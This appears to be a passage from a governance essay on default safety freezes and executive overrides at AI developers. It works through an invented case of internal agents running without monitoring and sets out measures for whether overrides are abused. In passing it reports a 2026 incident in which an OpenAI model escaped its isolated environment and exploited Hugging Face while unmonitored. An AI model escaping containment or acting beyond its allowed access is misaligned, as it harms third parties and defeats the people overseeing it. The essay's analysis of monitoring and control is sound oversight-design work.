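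The other argument for discretion is that the measurements are immature. When Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance in 2024, it said that such tests could miss new risks or be far too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A dispute over whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 is a poor basis for stopping a company's main work. Leaders who understand the evidence can also respond to problems that nobody listed in advance, as OpenAI's leaders did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

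Both arguments are strong against an automatic response but weaker against a default that leaders can override. If a test gives a false alarm, an executive can explain why and ask to go ahead. A rival's release of a similar model without protections can be a valid ground for an override, and OpenAI's 2025 framework shows that a company can write down such a ground in advance. Uncertain measurements can also hide real dangers. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold months before the company announced it, and a rule that requires clear evidence before any delay will tend to miss such cases.

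If a rival is always close behind, competition will justify every override request, and the default will soon have no effect. Each company may also wait for the others to adopt strong protections first. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure their risk against their competitors', they can all lower their standards together. A developer could limit overrides based on competition by requiring the executive to name the rival's model, show that it is publicly available with comparable capabilities, and give evidence that its safeguards are weaker. The override would lapse if the rival fixed its safeguards.

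A default can also be a short, fixed delay rather than an indefinite pause. Anthropic's old commitment had no end date and could have left the company unable to compete, so it was hard to believe that its leaders would keep it. Congress had the same problem with spending cuts that were too large to carry out. A delay of two or six weeks is more believable because Anthropic has since chosen delays of both lengths without waiting for its rivals. If its policy had made the six-week delay the default once the company crossed the research threshold, Amodei would have had to justify going ahead instead of deciding for himself whether to stop.

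## Designing and measuring an override procedure for an AI developer

Software companies already pause releases to keep their websites and apps reliable. Google has published a template for such a pause. It covers questions that an AI developer would also face, such as when the pause starts, what is exempt and who settles disputes.

### A release freeze in software

The team behind an online service might aim for 99.9% of users' requests to succeed. The other 0.1% is its *error budget*, the share of failures it will accept. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies the idea to an imaginary mobile game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. When errors over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team stops all changes and releases until the game is back within its target. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for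 the highest-priority problems, for which everybody drops other work.

The freeze applies whatever caused the errors, but the cause determines what the team works on during it. If the team's own bug used up the budget, the team must work on reliability. If a company-wide network fault did, or if the errors never reached a user, the team may keep building new features. Anyone who disputes the calculation or the required action can appeal to the chief technology officer, who decides.

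The template sets no conditions on that decision. The chief technology officer does not have to give written reasons or get a second signature, and the ruling has no end date. An AI developer could copy the trigger and the exceptions almost word for word, but would have to write its own override procedure.

Freezes can be softer than the template. Google Cloud (2018) says that one very bad day could freeze a team for a month, which "may not be acceptable", and suggests that the team at least release much less often. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, describe a service that fails half its requests for an hour and exceeds its monthly budget once its ordinary errors are added. Under their example policy, releases can continue if the reliability engineers know the cause and judge that it is rare or that the team has dealt with it. The engineers block releases if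 the budget is used up and nobody has found the cause.

According to McCoy and Forsgren's *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (2020), the oil services company Schlumberger freezes new features for 30 days when a service uses up its error budget or comes close. McCoy and Forsgren also advise companies to review the policy, and perhaps reapprove it, if people can't agree to apply a freeze. An AI developer should save any such review until the breach is over.

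There is little evidence on how often these freezes hold. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 professionals, and 90% of those with reliability targets said they took some action after missing one. The most common answer, internal action without discipline, could mean a month-long freeze or a meeting.

### An invented breach

The company, people and figures in this example are invented. A developer runs 2,000 AI agents internally to write code and carry out experiments. A monitoring system checks what the agents do, and the developer has set a limit of 2% on the share that run without it. At 09:00 on a Monday, 62 agents (3.1%) are running unmonitored because a research team started them with a new tool that doesn't send records to the monitoring system.

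This indicator measures a safeguard rather than a danger, so Campos and colleagues would call it a key control indicator. An incident in July 2026 shows why it matters. An OpenAI model escaped from its isolated environment and exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had underestimated the model and so was not monitoring it. Monitoring also takes about a fifth of the computing power involved, which gives staff a reason to go without it. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A limit of 2% is therefore looser than OpenAI's stated practice, and a real developer might prefer zero.

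By default, nobody may deploy a new agent starting 24 hours after the breach, except to fix a security problem or repair the monitoring. Agents already running continue. OpenAI took a comparable step in August 2026, when it said it was pausing internal Astra model activities that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many of these activities were still on hold later that month.

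The indicator is a share, so the developer could bring it down to 2% by starting 1,100 more monitored agents, without connecting any of the 62 unmonitored ones. The freeze prevents this, but an override would allow it. The developer therefore sets the target for ending the breach as a count of 32 unmonitored agents, which is 1.6% of the original 2,000. The margin below 2% follows Google Cloud's advice to wait until a fifth of the error budget is available again, so that the next small mistake doesn't restart the freeze.

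| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 (hour 0) | The monitoring system logs 3.1% and notifies the head of infrastructure, the head of security, the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee |
| Monday 11:00 (hour 2) | A security engineer recounts the agents and confirms the figure |
| Monday 16:00 (hour 7) | The head of research requests an override to start 100 monitored agents for an experiment |
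| Monday 19:00 (hour 10) | The head of security asks what the 62 unmonitored agents can access |
| Tuesday 09:00 (hour 24) | The override still lacks a second signature, so the deployment system starts refusing new agents |
| Tuesday 14:00 (hour 29) | The answer arrives: eight of the agents can change the company's main code. The head of research shuts them down, leaving 54 |
| Tuesday 15:00 (hour 30) | The head of security signs, and a 14-day override begins |
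| Tuesday 17:00 (hour 32) | The full board and outside assessors receive the record |
| Day 13 of the override | With 45 unmonitored agents left, the board renews the override once, to day 28 |
| Day 20 | The number falls to 31, and the breach ends |

The 24 hours run from the reading, so the recount doesn't delay the freeze. If the security engineer had found a counting error, the developer would have corrected the figure and kept the breach on file as a technical one. The head of research lost six hours of deployments by answering slowly. During a grace period, a team that hears about the breach on Monday can rush out new agents before Tuesday. The developer could require monitoring on any agent that starts during those hours, or drop the grace period for riskier work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a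 frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

The second signature mattered here because the head of security, who reports to the board, asked a question that prevented eight agents with access to the main code from continuing to run unmonitored.

Only the board can renew the override, and only once, for up to 14 days. If the directors don't meet in time, the freeze returns at 15:00 on day 14. If more than 32 unmonitored agents remain on day 28, the freeze returns automatically and nobody can lift it until the number comes down. This prospect gives the head of research a reason to lend engineers to the repair early.

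The same-day notice goes to people who can still object. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors like these could read the full record of an override. The invented developer publishes a shorter notice naming the two people who signed. It does so within 30 days after the breach ends, when an attacker can no longer use the gap in monitoring.

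### The override record

Thurgood's template begins by listing its author, reviewers and approvers, the date of approval and a date for revisiting it. An override needs the same information and some of the fields that Campos and colleagues suggest for a company's risk register, such as the person responsible for the risk and a plan with deadlines and resources. Campos and colleagues also want a company's chief risk officer to challenge decisions without being responsible for any specific risk. In the example, the head of infrastructure is responsible for connecting the agents, so the head of security is free to judge the request.

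| Field | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Breach | 3.1% against a limit of 2%, Monday 09:00, with the version of the counting method |
| Default | No new agents from Tuesday 09:00 |
| Person responsible for the risk | Head of infrastructure |
| Request | Head of research, Monday 16:00, for 100 monitored agents |
| Reasons | The experiment would lose computing time that the team had booked, and the new agents would all be monitored |
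| Strongest argument against | Nobody knew what the 62 agents had done or could reach |
| Second party | Head of security, who lacked evidence at first and signed after seeing the list of access rights |
| Conditions | Eight agents shut down, and no new unmonitored ones |
| Expiry and target | Day 14, with at most 32 unmonitored agents by the same counting method |
| Plan | Two engineers to connect the remaining agents, starting with those that have the most access |
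| Notices | Board and outside assessors, Tuesday 17:00 |
| Renewal | By the board on day 13, with 45 agents left |
| Outcome | 31 agents on day 20, with no change to the limit or the counting method |

The entry for reasons would be longer in practice, and the FRC's five marks of a good explanation are a sensible test for it. The developer should open a record when somebody requests an override, and keep the record even if the second party refuses or the requester withdraws the request. Refusals and withdrawn requests are some of the best evidence that a reviewer scrutinizes requests instead of approving them automatically.

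### Four measures

One record shows how one decision went. To find out whether the presumption holds over time, the developer can track four figures.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides divided by breaches that lasted beyond the 24 hours | Including breaches that ended sooner makes the rate look lower, although leaders had nothing to override |
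| Renewal rate | Renewed overrides divided by all overrides | Leaders may let an override lapse and request a new one for the same problem |
| Time back within the limit | Days from the first reading over the limit until the indicator meets its target, by the original method | Leaving out breaches that are still open hides the slowest repairs |
| Changes near a breach | Changes to the limit or the measuring model within 90 days of a breach, with the direction of each | A change on day 91 escapes the count, so the developer should list the dates too |

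In the invented case, it took 21 days to get back within the limit. If breaches with an override usually last much longer than breaches without one, overrides may be reducing the pressure to fix breaches. But leaders probably request overrides for the problems that are hardest to fix, so breaches with overrides would last somewhat longer even if overrides did no harm.

The last measure should show when leaders escape a freeze by changing what counts as a breach. Of the companies with reliability targets in McCoy and Forsgren's survey, 12% said that exceeding an error budget led them to review the target. A change soon after a breach may therefore be routine, so it also matters whether the change loosened or tightened the limit.

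### What six breaches can show

Suppose the developer has had six breaches that lasted beyond 24 hours, and leaders overrode none of them. That looks like a strong record. But if leaders override a share p of breaches in the long run, the probability of seeing no overrides in n breaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

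p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Breaches with no override | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Leaders who would override 39% of breaches still have a one-in-twenty chance of overriding none of the first six. With one breach a month, the developer would need almost five years without an override to show that the true rate is below 5%.

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends dividing three by the number of patients to estimate the upper limit of the risk. This shortcut works for more than 30 cases. For six cases it would give 50%, so the developer should use the full formula.

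A director who treats the upper limit of 39% as the actual override rate may scrap a procedure that works. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating upper limits as cautious estimates can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the record with what people already know. For example, if leaders override about 30% of breaches of the company's other limits, the developer could count that experience as ten breaches with three overrides. Adding the six new breaches, none of which was overridden, gives three overrides in sixteen breaches, or about 19%. The weight of ten is a judgement, and the developer should state it.

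Other results from six breaches are just as imprecise. Six overrides are compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, and three with anything from about 12% to 88%. Changes between years are also hard to interpret. If leaders used the override in four of six breaches last year and one of six this year, the new rules may have worked, but a split at least that favourable would occur about 12% of the time if nothing had changed.

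These calculations also assume that the breaches are independent. If one faulty tool caused all six in the same fortnight, the six provide little more information than one breach would. With so few breaches, the directors would learn more from reading all six records, which would take an afternoon, than from any percentage.

### Rates near zero and near 100%

An override rate near zero may mean that leaders accept the freeze. It may also mean that staff are starting agents under another name, that the security team is slow to log breaches, or that the head of security is so strict that nobody asks for an override even with a good case. The freeze might also be too mild for anyone to bother asking. The developer can test some of these explanations by comparing the deployment logs with the dates of the freezes, and by asking staff anonymously whether they dropped a request and why.

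A rate near 100% could come from a second party who signs everything, which calls for a tougher reviewer, or from a limit that mostly produces false alarms, which calls for a better limit. To tell which, the developer has to find out what happened during the overrides. This is difficult for this limit because nobody was watching the agents, though engineers may be able to reconstruct some of what the agents did from other systems' logs.

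A target for the override rate would be a mistake because the right rate varies between limits. In the worked example with losses of 5 and 10, leaders were right to override 70% of breaches, but for another limit the right figure might be 10%. A target would also encourage leaders to request unnecessary overrides or hide necessary ones.

### Choices without a settled answer

Some emergencies leave no time to collect two signatures, so stopping an agent should not require any. OpenAI's systems automatically stop work if a model in training reaches the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). An emergency is harder to handle when the freeze itself does damage. Suppose an attacker is inside the company's network on a Saturday night, and the security team needs new agents for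 something that the exception for security fixes doesn't cover. The developer could let one executive's signature lift the freeze for twelve hours, after which the freeze returns unless a second party agrees. It should count this as a full override, or people will start calling ordinary launches emergencies. Keeping a deputy on call to give the second signature may make the one-signature exception unnecessary, and reliability engineers already work in shifts like this.

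Another option is to ration overrides. Heggs, in *GCP DevOps Certification*, describes "silver bullet" tokens for software teams that have used up their error budget. Whoever wants the release gives a token to the reliability engineers, who don't return it. This wastes no staff time, but leaders still won't want to use a token on a weak case.

It is hard to choose the right number of override tokens. Take ten breaches from the worked example, three harmful and seven benign, and suppose leaders know the mix in advance and an override uses up only a token. With seven tokens, they would override all the benign cases, where a pause gains them least, and the total loss would be 22, the lowest possible. With three tokens, they would have to pause in four benign cases, and the loss would be 38, slightly worse than the 37 under full discretion. With ten, they would override everything, and the loss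 would return to 37. A developer rarely knows how many false alarms it will have in a year, so it probably works better to require board approval for overrides beyond the ration than to forbid them.

For some limits, the right number of overrides may be zero. Suppose leaders override every breach because a launch is at stake and they can't tell a real danger from a false alarm. With the same losses as before, plus a loss of 1.5 for each override, an automatic pause would be better if more than about 28% of breaches were harmful. If continuing in a harmful case caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to about 2.5%. An automatic response therefore suits limits where a mistake would be catastrophic or irreversible and a pause would do little harm, such as limits on a training model reaching the internet or on publishing a dangerous model's weights. It suits the 2% limit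 less well, since a breach may involve only harmless agents and a missing log file. But for agents that can change the main code, the developer could set a separate limit of zero and allow no override.

People also disagree about how realistic a rehearsal should be. Tipton and Bramley advise teams to "war-game" a policy with hypothetical cases. In one of theirs, a fault in an imaginary service uses up the error budget slowly, so the freeze begins only on day 20. By day 16, the engineers have tried a fix that failed, and two weeks of daily releases have made it impractical to go back to the old version. A developer that worked through a similar case might decide to warn its staff at 1.5% instead of waiting for 2%.

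Triggering a false breach in the live system tests whether the deployment system refuses new agents and whether anyone can reach the head of security on a Sunday, which a discussion around a table can't do. Few companies do anything similar. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, 17% of organisations said they regularly run resilience experiments on live systems. An unannounced drill gives the most realistic result, but it interrupts work, and after several drills staff may assume that a real breach is another one.

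The developer could also test the second party, the head of security, by occasionally submitting an override request with a planted flaw, such as a target measured by a new counting method. If the head of security signs it, the board learns that the review is weak before a real override depends on it. The head of security would have to agree to such tests in advance, and someone would have to make sure that no agent started running because of a test request.
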